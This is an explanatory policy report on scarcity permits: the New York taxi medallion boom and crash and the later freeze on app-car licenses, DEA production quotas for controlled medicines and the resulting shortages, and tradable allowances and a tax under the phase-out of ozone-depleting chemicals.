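The June 2013 and June 2014 ranges cover only individual medallions not reserved for a particular kind of car, and exclude part-shares and transfers within families. An individual medallion reserved for a wheelchair-accessible cab sold for $875,000 in June 2014. Fleet medallions sold for more, which may be why Chauffeur Driven puts the 2014 peak at $1.32 million.

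The two auction prices are the easiest to compare because both were for medallions reserved for wheelchair-accessible cabs. The price nearly doubled in about five years, while the number of medallions hardly changed and the city raised fares only once, by 17 percent in 2012. Income from a cab cannot have grown nearly as fast, so under the valuation formula most of the increase must have come from cheaper borrowing or from buyers' growing confidence that the income would last and rise.

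The city had a stake in that confidence because it sold new medallions itself. At the late 2013 auction it sold 100 pairs, and it planned to sell some 2,000 more medallions over the next three years. It collected the scarcity rent on each one in advance, so its revenue depended on a high price. In February 2025 the commission's chairman, David Do, told the city council that the commission neither forecasts medallion values nor plays a part in them, according to the transcript in citymeetings.nyc's *Current medallion values and TLC's role in the market*. But the commission still sets fares, caps lease charges and decides how many competing cars to license, all of which affect what a medallion is worth.

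Most buyers took out loans secured by the medallion. While prices rose, a lender could recover the loan by selling the medallion, even if the driver earned too little to repay it. An owner could also refinance at the higher price and take out cash. Many lenders also asked for a personal guarantee, which put the driver's other property at risk, sometimes including a home. Medallion lenders were not required to check whether borrowers could repay, and the Task Force recommended that Congress or the state require it.

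Some loan contracts contained a confession of judgment, in which borrowers agree in advance not to contest the lender's claim in court. The Task Force recommended banning these clauses for all borrowers. They were still common in 2024, when 110 of the 128 loans that licensed brokers reported arranging contained one, according to the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Office of Financial Stability Annual Report 2024*. None was an interest-only loan, one of the riskier kinds.

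### Uber and Lyft enter by another license

Uber began operating in New York in 2011 and Lyft in 2014. Neither needed medallions, because their drivers used ordinary for-hire vehicle licenses. Those licenses covered rides booked in advance, and the commission treated a phone request as a booking even if the car arrived three minutes later. For passengers this was close to hailing a cab, and outside Manhattan it was usually better. These licenses had no cap, so the companies could add cars as fast as drivers signed up. By August 2019 the city had 120,126 licensed for-hire vehicles, almost nine for every medallion, although that count includes the older car services.

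Medallion owners and their lenders argued that the city had sold or recognized an exclusive right and then let others ignore it. Credit unions that had lent against medallions sued over the commission's treatment of app requests, and a state judge in Queens ruled against them in 2015.

The leading federal decision came from Chicago, where the city had let ride-hailing companies operate under lighter rules than taxis. Taxi owners claimed that Chicago had taken their property without compensation. In October 2016 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, rejected the claim in an opinion by Judge Richard Posner. He reasoned that Chicago had not confiscated any medallions and that owners could still run their cabs. A medallion gives its owner the right to operate a taxi but no right to keep out competitors, just as someone with a license to run a coffee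 shop cannot stop the city from licensing a tea shop next door. The owners also objected to the lighter rules, but the court found those rules reasonable because app customers sign up with the company beforehand, while people who hail a cab on the street know nothing about the driver.

The ruling did not bind courts in New York, but medallion owners fared no better there. They could expect protection if the city revoked their permits, but they had none if it licensed a close substitute. A buyer who paid a million dollars in 2014 was therefore betting that the city would not let the other license become one.

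### Lending and the apps as causes of the crash

The Task Force correctly blamed speculation, risky lending and poor oversight for the debts, and the apps for making them impossible to repay.

The apps explain most of the fall in price. Medallions sold in early 2018 for less than a third of the 2008 auction price, and they have never recovered. If easy credit alone had inflated the price, the crash should have only returned it to roughly its level before credit became easy. The article that UTRC circulated attributed the loss to competition from Uber and Lyft, which had cut drivers' earnings and made it harder for owners to find someone to drive the second shift. Owners earn nothing from an idle shift, so the rent fell along with the price. Easy loans may also have raised the 2008 price, so the comparison is inexact.

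The pandemic came too late to be the main cause of the fall in medallion prices. It probably helps explain the low of May 2021, but the average price in 2025 was only about $28,000 higher, even though taxi trips had recovered strongly by then.

Lending explains why medallion prices rose so high and why their fall did so much damage. Few drivers could have paid a million dollars without large loans. In June 2014, three years after Uber arrived, medallions still sold for close to that price, so lenders and buyers had continued to treat the risk of competition as negligible. When prices fell, owners lost the savings they had put into their medallions, and those who had borrowed also owed lenders several times what the medallions would sell for.

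### Who lost, and what the relief did

People who sold before 2014 kept their gains, as Tullock's account of transitional gains would predict, and the city kept its auction money. The losses fell on late buyers, lenders and owners who had refinanced. Several credit unions that specialized in medallion loans became insolvent. *Fare hikes on yellow taxi cabs could keep drivers out of poverty* (Khalifeh, 2026) reports that at least eight drivers in the struggling industry died by suicide in 2018.

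By 2021 about 3,000 owner-drivers owed an average of $550,000 each. Repaying that much over 25 years at 7.3 percent, the terms the city later negotiated, would cost about $48,000 a year. In 2024 the average driver collected $48,698 in fares, tips and surcharges, before paying for gas, insurance or the car.

The first relief program, which the city announced in March 2021, gave lenders a grant if they restructured a small owner's loan. Drivers thought it far too little and went on hunger strike outside City Hall. That November the city reached a larger deal with the drivers' union and Marblegate, the investment firm that had bought much of the debt. It took effect a year later and worked in three steps:

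1. The lender cut any debt above $200,000 to that amount.
2. The city paid the lender $30,000 per medallion, which reduced the debt to $170,000.
3. The driver repaid the rest over 25 years at 7.3 percent, or about $1,230 a month, and no longer had to give a personal guarantee.

The city also put $50 million into a reserve fund that covers missed payments. By the end of 2024 the two programs had canceled $473 million of debt for 2,042 owners, an average of about $232,000 each.

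The relief made the debts bearable but left them higher than the value of the medallions. A driver who started with $170,000 of debt holds a medallion worth about $107,000. At the end of 2025, 29 percent of Marblegate's loans under the larger program were delinquent, and the reserve fund, which had about $30 million left, was making the payments on all those past their grace period. Fleet owners were largely outside the program, and many had not settled. Marblegate held another $168.6 million of loans on 484 medallions, or about $348,000 per medallion, and nearly all of these loans were in default.

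Marblegate did better than the drivers. It bought the loans in bulk from their original lenders at a large discount, usually after the borrowers had stopped paying, so it had paid much less than $236.6 million for the debt it forgave under the program. It also received $44.5 million of the city's grants. It came to own about 2,147 medallions through foreclosures and settlements, and with its loans it has an interest in about 29 percent of all medallions. The council had abolished the distinction between individual and fleet medallions in 2017, so the Haas Act's protection for small owners was gone when the crash moved so many medallions to one company.

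Most yellow cab drivers now lease their cabs, so lease terms affect how much of any fare increase they keep. In December 2022 the city raised fares for the first time in ten years, by about 23 percent per ride. Weekly lease payments have risen 32 percent since 2022, while drivers' total operating costs have risen 16 percent. Drivers take home between $40,000 and $58,000 a year before taxes. The commission suggested in November 2026 that regular fare increases could keep them out of poverty. The owner of a scarce permit can usually capture part of any increase in what the permit earns, so some of the money from higher fares would probably go to the companies that lease out cabs. More expensive cars and insurance may also explain some of the rise in lease payments, and the commission could limit the rest through its control of lease terms.

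Some drivers try to stop leasing by buying a car in installments. Babacar Dem, who had driven since 2001, signed a contract in 2025 to own his cab after three years of paying at least $800 a week. He was about $3,800 behind when he died during a shift in August 2026, one of at least four yellow cab drivers who died at work that summer, according to *Driving to death* (Khalifeh, 2026).

### The freeze of 2018

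In August 2018 the city council passed Local Law 147, which let the commission limit the number of for-hire vehicle licenses. New licenses stopped almost at once, and the commission has extended the freeze ever since. Existing license holders could renew, so this was another case of grandfathering. The freeze has been less strict than the machine gun registry because the commission reviews it regularly and has always exempted wheelchair-accessible cars.

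The number of licensed cars fell 14 percent, from 120,126 in August 2019 to 103,618 in February 2026, according to the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *February 2026 For-Hire Vehicle License Review* (2026). Monthly trips rose 4.6 percent between December 2024 and December 2025, to about 24 million, and monthly trips per car rose from about 218 to 232 over roughly the same year. The cap limited the number of cars but not how many trips each made, much as the machine gun registry limited the number of guns but did not stop owners from fitting better parts.

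The freeze also made the license for app-based cars a scarce permit, which drivers call a plate. A new driver without one usually has to rent a car that already has one. The weekly rent covers both the car and the plate, so the driver pays a premium for scarcity to whoever held a license when the freeze began.

Until 2021 an exemption for electric cars limited that rent, because a driver who bought an electric car could get a new plate for it instead of renting an existing one. In October 2023 the commission reopened the exemption without a numerical limit, to help electrify the fleet. Thousands of drivers rushed to apply so they could stop renting. The taxi drivers' union sued, and within days a judge blocked the plan, Streetsblog NYC reported that November. The union represents drivers of both app cars and yellow cabs, who could lose income if many new cars entered the market.

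Electric cars have since had to come from within the capped fleet. In the year to February 2026, drivers converted 959 licensed cars to electric power, and the commission issued no new licenses reserved for electric cars. It issued 1,241 new licenses in total, 97 percent of them for wheelchair-accessible cars. The exemption for these cars has thus given drivers a strong reason to buy them, even though they cost more to buy and run.

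### The regulator's reasons for keeping the freeze

In its review, the commission considers driver pay, service outside Manhattan, congestion and the supply of electric chargers. In 2026 it concluded that more licenses would not benefit the industry or the city, although some drivers and car companies had asked for them.

The review found that the median Uber or Lyft driver grossed between $1,100 and $1,400 a week, much as in every year since 2021. Prices have risen considerably since then, so that pay buys less. The figures also do not separate the effect of the freeze from that of the city's minimum pay rules, which date from 2019. The commission has raised the minimum rates eight times, six of them for inflation. The companies responded in part by locking drivers out of their apps when demand was low, and some drivers said they lost nearly half their income until the commission tightened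 the rules in June 2025. The review does not examine what drivers pay to rent a plate, the cost that the freeze most directly raises.

Uber also limits how many drivers can join. In December 2025, its waitlist held about 10,000 newly licensed drivers, while 2,971 medallions were in storage (AutoMarketplace, 2025, *Uber Opens NYC Driver Waitlist as FHV Trips Rise*). The supply of yellow cabs was limited by a shortage of drivers who would choose a cab over an app car and of vehicles that met the rules, not by the number of medallions or of people willing to drive.

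The evidence on service is stronger. The average wait for an Uber or Lyft rose from 4.8 minutes in January 2025 to 5.4 minutes a year later, but stayed within the range of 4.5 to 6.6 minutes recorded since 2018. Trips grew by 7 to 9 percent in every borough except Manhattan, where they fell 6 percent. Much of that fall occurred because Uber now forwards many requests to yellow cabs, including more than 800,000 in Manhattan in a single month. This frees Uber's own cars for other areas and gives cab drivers the dispatch system that Fréchette and his colleagues had simulated. A skeptic could reply that the range of waiting times comes almost entirely from years under the freeze, so it cannot show how short waits would be without the freeze.

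The case for the freeze as a way to reduce congestion is weaker. Traffic in central Manhattan kept slowing for years after the freeze began and sped up only in 2025, when the state began charging vehicles to enter the area. Vehicle entries fell 11 percent between January and October of that year, and speeds inside the zone rose 4.6 percent. The charge was $1.50 per trip for app cars and $0.75 for taxis. Over roughly the same period, taxi trips in the zone rose 17 percent while Uber and Lyft trips fell 4.5 percent. Traffic might have slowed even more without the freeze, but speeds had not risen in the six years before the charge.

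The medallion cap and the freeze on app-car licenses now support each other. Marblegate's annual report lists the freeze and the minimum pay rules among the policies that hold up medallion values. It also cites a bill proposed in January 2025 that would require any driverless car in a ride-hailing fleet to have a medallion and a human operator. The company calls driverless cars its most important long-term competitive threat and says the bill could make medallions considerably more valuable.

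## Controlled medicines in the United States: annual production quotas

Any qualified company in the United States may register to make medicines with a high risk of abuse, but the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), a law enforcement agency, decides how many grams of each substance all the companies together may produce in a year. New York did the reverse with taxis, capping the number of cars but not how many passengers each one could carry.

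The caps apply to two classes of drugs. Schedule I drugs, such as heroin, have no accepted medical use in the United States. Schedule II drugs have an accepted use but carry a high risk of abuse. They include the opioid painkillers oxycodone, morphine and fentanyl, and the stimulants prescribed for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Congress set up the system in 1970 on the theory that if companies make only what patients need, less will be diverted to illegal use. Companies may not sell their quotas, so scarcity can't be measured by a market price, as it can with taxi medallions. A cap set too low leads instead to shortages at pharmacies and hospitals.

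### From a national ceiling to one factory

Loor (2026), in *Quota Virtual Diversion Awareness Training*, set out the steps for manufacturers on behalf of DEA's quota section.

1. DEA proposes a national ceiling for each substance, takes public comments and publishes a final figure. It usually revises the figure once during the year.
2. It divides the ceiling among the companies that make the active ingredient. In Loor's example, the ceiling is 244 kilograms, five companies receive 24, 20, 30, 55 and 100, and DEA holds back the remaining 15.
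3. It decides separately how much of the ingredient each company may buy to turn into tablets or injections, or to package.
4. It limits how much each company may keep in stock.

For 2026, DEA set production ceilings for 293 Schedule I substances and 77 in Schedule II. At the start of the year, they ranged from a few grams of obscure compounds to 58.3 metric tons of methylphenidate, an ADHD stimulant. DEA weighs past sales, stocks, expected exports, companies' applications and a forecast of medical need from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. A 2018 law, the SUPPORT Act, requires DEA to estimate how much of five opioids is diverted and subtract that amount from their ceilings.

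One medicine can require several quotas. A company that extracts morphine from imported poppy straw needs one quota to buy the straw and another to make the morphine. The company that puts the morphine into capsules needs a quota to buy it, and so does the company that bottles the capsules, but the distributor does not. DEA also tends to grant each quota in installments, so a company may have to apply several times a year. Across a few dozen substances, this adds up to roughly 4,000 decisions a year, according to *Fixing the controlled substance quota system* (2026). The paper, from the Washington think tank Brookings, calls for Congress to take quotas away from DEA.

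DEA sets the stock limits as a share of a company's yearly "net disposals", which are mostly its sales. The limits depend on what the company makes, and DEA tightened them in 2023.

| Type of company | Normal stock | DEA suspends the quota above | DEA restores it below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers of active ingredients | 40% | 55% | 50% |
| Makers of tablets and capsules | 35% | 50% | 45% |
| Makers of liquid injections | 50% | 65% | 60% |

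The limits apply to raw material and half-finished batches as well as finished medicine, so a company with a broken filling line can be at its limit while it has little to ship.

### How a ceiling can hold itself down

The DEA relies heavily on past sales to estimate need. When a production quota is too low, it limits sales, so last year's sales reflect last year's quota as well as patients' needs.

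Suppose patients need 100 kilograms of a hypothetical medicine, and the regulator sets each new production ceiling 5 percent above the latest sales. In the second year, new diagnoses raise the need to 120 kilograms, where it stays. In the third year, a factory breaks down and cannot use 15 kilograms of its quota.

| Year | Need (kg) | Ceiling (kg) | Sales (kg) | Shortfall (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
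| 1 | 100 | 105 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 120 | 105 | 105 | 15 |
| 3 | 120 | 110 | 95 | 25 |
| 4 | 120 | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| 5 | 120 | 105 | 105 | 15 |

By the fourth year the factory is running again, but the regulator has taken the third year's poor sales as a sign of lower need and cut the ceiling. Because of the breakdown, the ceiling passes 120 kilograms in the eighth year instead of the fifth, and patients wait three years longer. If the regulator added no margin to past sales, the ceiling would never reach that level.

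DEA does not base its quotas on past sales alone. In *Established Aggregate Production Quotas for Schedule I and II Controlled Substances* (2026), it replied to public comments that it also uses current prescription data and FDA's projections. It has raised some ceilings well ahead of sales. But records of filled prescriptions, like sales records, miss patients who leave the pharmacy with nothing. FDA's projections help only to the extent that they draw on other evidence, such as new diagnoses or reports from pharmacies.

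The history of methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin and Concerta, somewhat resembles the example. DEA set its ceiling at 57.4 million grams in 2021, cut it to 41.8 million, and raised it to 53.3 million after a shortage began, according to *DEA Raises Adderall Production Quotas for the First Time* in Filter, a magazine critical of American drug policy. The ceiling did not return to its 2021 level until October 2025.

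### Two shortages with different causes

ADHD stimulants have been hard to find since October 2022. In a survey by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), more than seven in ten adults who took stimulants for ADHD in 2023 reported difficulty filling their prescriptions. The shortage of injectable morphine, hydromorphone and fentanyl, which hospitals use in surgery and at the end of life, began in 2017. In a recent survey of hospital pharmacy executives, 79 percent said the shortage had forced meaningful changes in patient care. One in five clinicians reported medication errors or near misses, mainly because staff had to use unfamiliar substitutes and convert the doses.

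The national ceiling is almost certainly not what limits the supply of injectable opioids. DEA calculates that injectable products use less than 5 percent of the relevant quotas, and the rest goes into tablets, patches and other forms. Hospitals could double their use and still take up less than a tenth of the ceiling. Brookings accepts this figure, though it is hostile to DEA's management.

Many injectable drugs that have no quota are also scarce. In April 2026 FDA's shortage list included sterile water, dextrose and sodium bicarbonate. Factories that make sterile injections often have to stop because of contamination or broken equipment. Quotas cannot cause these shortages, but they can make shortages of controlled medicines last longer, because another factory with an idle line and trained staff must ask DEA for permission before it makes or buys more than its share. Brookings' *Bound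 by quota* (2026) found that shortages of Schedule II medicines last unusually long.

Premier (2025), a company that buys supplies for hospitals, warned that cutting the national opioid ceilings could make the injectable shortages worse. The 5 percent figure is evidence against this, unless DEA responds to a lower ceiling by cutting every company's quota proportionally. DEA says it can adjust individual quotas without changing the ceiling.

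The national ceiling is a much more likely cause of the stimulant shortage, partly because tablets are easier to make than sterile injections. Demand grew when doctors began prescribing by video during the pandemic, but DEA held the ceiling for d-amphetamine, the main ingredient of Adderall, at 21.2 million grams from 2021 until October 2025. When one stimulant runs out, doctors also switch patients to another whose ceiling doesn't account for them, so the shortage spreads.

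### The increases of 2025 and 2026

DEA has raised the stimulant ceilings several times since autumn 2025. The quantities below are in millions of grams. "For sale" excludes material that companies convert into another drug.

| Substance | Before the increases | October 2025 | January 2026 | November 10, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d-Amphetamine, for sale | 21.2 | 26.5 | 26.5 | Raised |
| Methylphenidate, for sale | 53.3 | 58.3 | 58.3 | Raised |
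| Lisdexamfetamine (Vyvanse) | 32.7 | 39.9 | 51.3 | Not in the order |

In October 2025, DEA issued its *Adjustment to the Aggregate Production Quota for d-Amphetamine (For Sale) and Methylphenidate* under the part of the law that deals with shortages, but it denied that the old ceilings had been too low for patients. It said companies had asked for unexpectedly large amounts to develop new products.

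The January 2026 quotas raised lisdexamfetamine by 28 percent. DEA had expected domestic use to grow by about 9 percent and exports by about 15 percent, according to *DEA Caps 2026 Drug Production* (PolicyRisk, 2025), a summary of the proposal. An increase this large shows that DEA can look beyond last year's sales when it sets quotas. DEA mostly cut opioid quotas, after medical use of opioids fell by about 10.6 percent in 2024. It cut oxycodone by more than 6 percent and hydrocodone and codeine by less. It raised morphine by 10.5 percent, a month after proposing a slight reduction (Anson, *DEA Cuts Oxycodone Supply, But Raises Production of Morphine in Surprise Move*, 2026).

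On November 10, 2026, DEA again used the shortage provision to raise four ceilings: d-amphetamine for sale, methylphenidate for sale, hydromorphone, and d,l-amphetamine, a mixture also used in Adderall. The hydromorphone increase seems inconsistent with the agency's statement in January that injectable shortages do not usually require a change to the ceiling. On November 25, with five weeks of the year left, DEA proposed further changes to the 2026 quotas (DEA, 2026).

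Making medicine takes months, and unused quota expires on December 31, so an increase in November can do little to raise that year's production. Some companies may be able to buy extra ingredient in December and make it into tablets the next year, if their stock limits allow. The 2027 quotas are also late. DEA's rules call for national ceilings by September 1, but the agency did not publish its proposal until November 10.

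In April 2026 FDA still listed generic Adderall tablets, lisdexamfetamine and extended-release methylphenidate as in shortage, along with injectable morphine, hydromorphone and fentanyl. In June the American Society of Health-System Pharmacists listed both immediate-release and extended-release generic Adderall as in shortage. ISSUP's *Is Adderall Still in Shortage in 2026?* (2026) reported that supply had improved after the quota increases but remained uneven, especially at the higher doses adults usually take. In September Brookings described both the stimulant and the injectable opioid shortages as continuing.

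### Quota that nobody uses

DEA's main defense is that companies leave much of their quota unused. In August 2023, DEA and FDA wrote in a public letter that makers of amphetamine medicines had sold only about 70 percent of their quota in 2022. DEA calculated that they could have made and shipped about a billion more doses. If that is right, a higher national ceiling would not by itself have ended the shortage.

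Critics reply that a company can hold a large quota it cannot use. Some installments arrive too late in the year to turn into finished medicine. The quota for making an ingredient may not match the quota for buying it, even within one factory. If a plant breaks down, it keeps its quota. DEA reads the law as letting it take back quota only when a company loses its registration or the national ceiling falls for everyone. Otherwise it waits for the company to give the quota up, and a company that does so may receive less the next year. DEA is often reluctant to give a competitor more, because the broken plant's quota still counts as available.

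Both accounts can be true because they concern different levels of the system. The 70 percent figure is strong evidence against the claim that the national ceiling alone held production down in 2022, but weak evidence that companies could easily have made more. It does not distinguish companies that chose not to produce from those that received their quota late or could not use it. Company-level data on when each quota installment arrived and how much went unused would help settle the question, but DEA treats such data as confidential business information.

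The unused amounts can also push the next ceiling down, as in the third year of the invented example. *Bound by quota* recommends letting companies carry unused quota into the following year, so that one bad year does not lower supply permanently. Letting companies trade quota would be another remedy. A dairy farmer in Alberta with a sick herd can rent out quota, but an American drug company cannot even move quota between two of its own registered sites, according to Loor's slides.

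DEA has tried to improve the timing of its quotas. In 2023 it began issuing Schedule II quotas quarterly, although manufacturers warned that this would make planning "extremely difficult if not untenable". It reversed the change when shortages of injectable opioids loomed. Buyers of most Schedule II ingredients now receive quota twice a year, and makers of injections once a year. In May 2026 the agency proposed asking each applicant how long it takes to start production, receive ingredients and ship finished goods, according to PolicyRisk's *DEA Proposes Changes to Drug Quota Applications* (2026). The agency expects the questions to add about 20 minutes to each form. Brookings (2026) objected in July that better timing helps only when production goes to plan, while shortages start when a batch fails or a machine breaks.

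### What the quotas do to newcomers

A new company can apply for quota without buying out an existing one, but the rules still favor incumbents. DEA considers a company's historical share of the market when it sets a quota for an active ingredient, and the stock limits depend partly on past sales.

Suppose two companies make the same tablet and each expects to sell 20 kilograms this year. The older company also sold 20 kilograms last year, and the newcomer sold none. The normal stock is 35 percent of average sales over the two years, so the older company may hold 7 kilograms and the newcomer only 3.5, although they expect the same sales this year. A company that increases production to cover a competitor's shortage has the same problem to a lesser degree. The limit at which DEA suspends a quota is more generous to newcomers, because it depends on expected sales for the current year.

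Newcomers also need quota before they have anything to sell, because FDA will not approve a generic drug without test batches, and these count against the national ceiling. DEA attributed its October 2025 increases to a surge in requests for product development. This suggests that the old ceilings were becoming an obstacle to new products, even if they were high enough for patients, as the agency insisted.

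Quotas may also affect which version of a drug companies make. DEA usually caps the substance as a whole, so a company with a limited amount of the ingredient has a reason to use it in the brand or form that earns the most per gram. Brookings argues that the cheaper versions many patients depend on then run short. The company gains from the scarcity through a higher profit per gram.

### Did lower opioid quotas reduce misuse?

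DEA keeps tight limits because people misuse prescription drugs, sometimes fatally. Prescription painkillers helped start the American opioid epidemic, and nonmedical use of ADHD stimulants is common. But quotas hardly restrained production during the early years of the epidemic. The Justice Department inspector general's 2019 review of DEA's work on opioid diversion found that the agency had raised the oxycodone ceiling by about 400 percent between 2002 and 2013. Congress then pressed DEA to cut quotas, and the SUPPORT Act added the subtraction for diversion.

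It is hard to tell what the later quota cuts achieved. Doctors were already writing fewer prescriptions, states had begun to track them in databases, and police were closing clinics that sold prescriptions for cash. Brookings credits these measures with the fall in misuse of opioid tablets, which is plausible but unproven because it offers no study that separates their effects from those of the quotas. Lower prescribing also leads the DEA to set lower quotas, so a simultaneous fall in both does not show that the quotas reduced prescribing.

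The best evidence on what happens when a misused medicine becomes harder to get comes from studies of a change to a single product, not studies of quotas. In August 2010 the manufacturer of OxyContin, a slow-release oxycodone pill, replaced it with a version that was hard to crush or dissolve, and therefore hard to snort or inject. Patients who swallowed the pill as directed could still use it, but many people who misused it lost their preferred drug almost at once.

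*How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2019) attributes a quadrupling of the heroin death rate to the reformulated pill. Opioid use stopped rising in August 2010, and heroin deaths began to climb the next month, faster in places where both heroin and opioids had been easier to get. The paper finds no reduction in combined heroin and opioid deaths, because each opioid death that the change prevented was replaced by a heroin death.

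Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared states by how common OxyContin misuse was before 2010. Heroin deaths later rose more in states where misuse had been more common. In 2021, Powell and Pacula extended the comparison to later years and found that these states also had larger increases in deaths involving fentanyl and cocaine. The comparison assumes that heroin and fentanyl dealers did not move into those states for unrelated reasons. Because there was a sudden change within a month of the new pill's release, such moves are less of a worry for the heroin deaths than for the fentanyl deaths years later.

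Unlike the new pill, a quota cut is gradual, falls on legitimate patients as well as people who misuse the drug, and leaves a company able to respond by changing what it makes. Still, the studies show that people dependent on a drug may turn to an illegal substitute that is already sold nearby. Several people who commented on the 2026 quotas feared that patients in chronic pain would turn to illegal drugs. DEA answered that its quotas reduce overdoses from diverted medicines, and it warned patients that pills from unregistered websites may contain fentanyl. The CDC has given a similar warning about counterfeit Adderall. These warnings describe a real danger, but they do not address the objection that a shortage makes such pills more tempting.

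The subtraction for diversion is also disputed. Brookings argues that medical need does not include diverted drugs, so subtracting them leaves patients short. That would be right if DEA measured need directly, but Brookings also complains that DEA relies on past sales, and a pill that is later resold has usually been counted as a sale. An estimate based on sales therefore already includes many diverted pills, so there is some logic in subtracting them. A stronger objection is that lowering the total would not remove only the pills that would have been diverted, so a pharmacy that serves cancer patients may run out.

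DEA's measure of diversion raises a similar difficulty because it counts signs such as payment in cash or prescriptions from several doctors. Commenters pointed out that an uninsured patient, or one whose doctor has retired, would show the same signs. DEA replied that the number of such patients would be minimal.

### Which agency should set the cap

According to Brookings, none of the inspector general's nine recommendations in 2019 proposed using quotas against diversion. The recommendations dealt with registration, data on suspicious orders, electronic prescriptions and cooperation between agencies. This supports the view that diversion is better fought where it happens, among distributors, prescribers and pharmacies. It does not show that quotas are useless, since a review of enforcement had little reason to redesign them.

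Brookings wants Congress to give quota-setting to FDA and leave policing to DEA. A commission appointed by President Kennedy recommended a similar split in 1963, with the Justice Department investigating trafficking and the health department regulating legal production, including quotas. In 1970 Congress followed the advice about trafficking but gave the attorney general authority over quotas too. DEA took over the work after it was created in 1973.

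The case for having FDA set the quotas instead of DEA rests on incentives. Politicians and the public blame a drug enforcement agency for diverted pills far more than for unfilled prescriptions, so it has reason to set the cap low. FDA has to answer for shortages. It also inspects the factories, so it could give more quota to reliable ones and set amounts for particular forms of a drug, such as an injection that hospitals lack. DEA would still approve registrations, inspect security and suspend companies.

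FDA has long said that it does not tell companies what to make. Brookings replies that a quota only permits production, and that FDA already favors some companies when it speeds up applications during a shortage. It is unclear whether FDA would be freer from politics than DEA. Congress used hearings, letters and finally a statute to press DEA to cut opioid quotas, and it could do the same to FDA. Brookings expects FDA to respond with conditions on prescribing and dispensing, because the agency would also have to answer for patients who went without treatment. This prediction is reasonable but untested.

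Transferring quota-setting to FDA would leave some problems in place. FDA already supplies forecasts to DEA, and Brookings concedes that FDA would need better prescription data to estimate need. DEA would still issue import permits for raw materials such as poppy straw, and could undercut FDA's figures by delaying those permits. But much of the system comes from DEA's own regulations, so DEA could remove the separate quotas for buying ingredients, relax the stock limits and build reserves into the ceilings without a new law. Congress has held repeated hearings on drug shortages and introduced many bills, but none of the bills deals with the quotas.

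## Ozone-depleting chemicals: tradable allowances under a shrinking cap

Unlike the DEA's drug quotas, which can rise when medical need grows, the American cap on ozone-depleting chemicals could only fall, and companies knew years in advance that it would reach zero. The cap largely did what its designers intended, but it also led to a wave of smuggling, and it would have enriched a handful of producers if Congress had not taxed the chemicals.

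### The treaty and the allowances

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to cool refrigerators and car air conditioners, blow foam and clean circuit boards. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that these gases could reach the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields the ground from harmful ultraviolet radiation. In 1985 scientists reported a large loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited five CFCs and three halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers.

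From July 1989 the Montreal Protocol required each industrial country to hold its production and consumption of CFCs to 1986 levels, and to halve them by the end of the 1990s, according to EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1992). Consumption meant production plus imports minus exports, so a country could not comply by closing its factories and buying abroad. The treaty weighted each chemical by how much ozone it destroys and limited the total, so producers could change the mix. Developing countries that used little had ten more years to comply. Members also had to stop importing the chemicals from countries that stayed out, which gave exporters a reason to join. By 1992 the treaty had 81 members, which accounted for more than 90 percent of world consumption.

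Tradable permits suit this kind of harm, because a kilogram of a given CFC does the same damage wherever somebody releases it.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) divided the American limit into allowances in August 1988. It gave them free to existing producers and importers in proportion to their 1986 volumes, a practice called grandfathering. DuPont received 45.9 percent of the CFC consumption allowances, Allied-Signal 24.4 percent and three smaller domestic producers 26.1 percent. Eight importers shared the remaining 3.6 percent.

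Companies could not get more allowances by producing more, because the baseline year had already passed. *EPA's Safety Assessment of Substitutes for Ozone-Depleting Chemicals and Legal Issues* (Hembra 1989), testimony from Congress's auditing agency, reports that American output of the two main CFCs grew by 11 and 14 percent in 1987. That growth did not increase producers' allowances, so even the freeze forced them to cut back. Machine gun makers, by contrast, could add to their registered stock until the deadline.

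A company needed both a production allowance and a consumption allowance to produce a kilogram of a regulated chemical, but only a consumption allowance to import one. EPA gave the example of a producer with 20 kilograms of production allowances and 15 of consumption allowances, which could make only 15 kilograms. If it then exported five of them, EPA would give it five more consumption allowances, and it could make another five kilograms. Allowances expired at the end of each period, so companies could not save them. Under the 1992 rules, a company that sold allowances also gave up an extra 1 percent of the amount sold, so every trade slightly reduced the total.

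This system was cheap to run. EPA estimated that regulating equipment factory by factory would cost companies $227 million at the start and $122 million a year afterwards, while a system based on permits or fees would have a starting cost of $1 million to $1.9 million.

The cap then shrank faster than planned, as new measurements showed ozone disappearing more quickly than scientists had expected. In 1990 the treaty's members agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and two years later they moved the date up to January 1, 1996. Halon production ended in January 1994. EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1994) describes exceptions to the phase-out that let companies keep making CFCs for essential uses, for conversion into other chemicals, and for export to developing countries, up to 15 percent of their baseline.

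### A tax on the windfall

In *Comments of the Staff of the Bureau of Economics* (1988), economists at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, urged EPA to auction the allowances instead of giving producers a windfall. They argued that the five producers might hoard allowances to raise prices further. They also thought the windfall would weaken producers' incentive to invent substitutes, because a good substitute would lower the value of their own allowances.

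Some people replied that producers needed the windfall from free allowances to pay for research. The economists answered that a company can borrow to develop a profitable product, regardless of what it earns from the old one. EPA agreed that windfalls might delay substitutes, but it chose free allowances because they were clearly lawful and simple to administer. Hembra pointed out that if a court had struck down an auction, the United States might have missed its treaty obligations.

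In 1989 Congress addressed the problem with a tax. If a pound of CFC costs 70 cents to make and the cap raises its price to $1.50, the scarcity rent is 80 cents. A tax of 50 cents leaves the price at $1.50, because buyers will still pay that for the limited supply, and producers keep only 30 cents of the rent. A tax of $1.37 exceeds the rent, so producers need $2.07 to cover their costs and the tax. Buyers want less at that price, and production falls below the cap.

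The tax on ozone-depleting chemicals started at $1.37 a pound, about twice the price of the product, according to ILSR, a research group that promotes local economies. It rose quickly. OpenJurist's *26 USC 4681* gives the rate as $5.35 in 1995 plus 45 cents for each later year, multiplied by a factor for how much ozone the chemical destroys. The tax brought in about $515 million in 1995.

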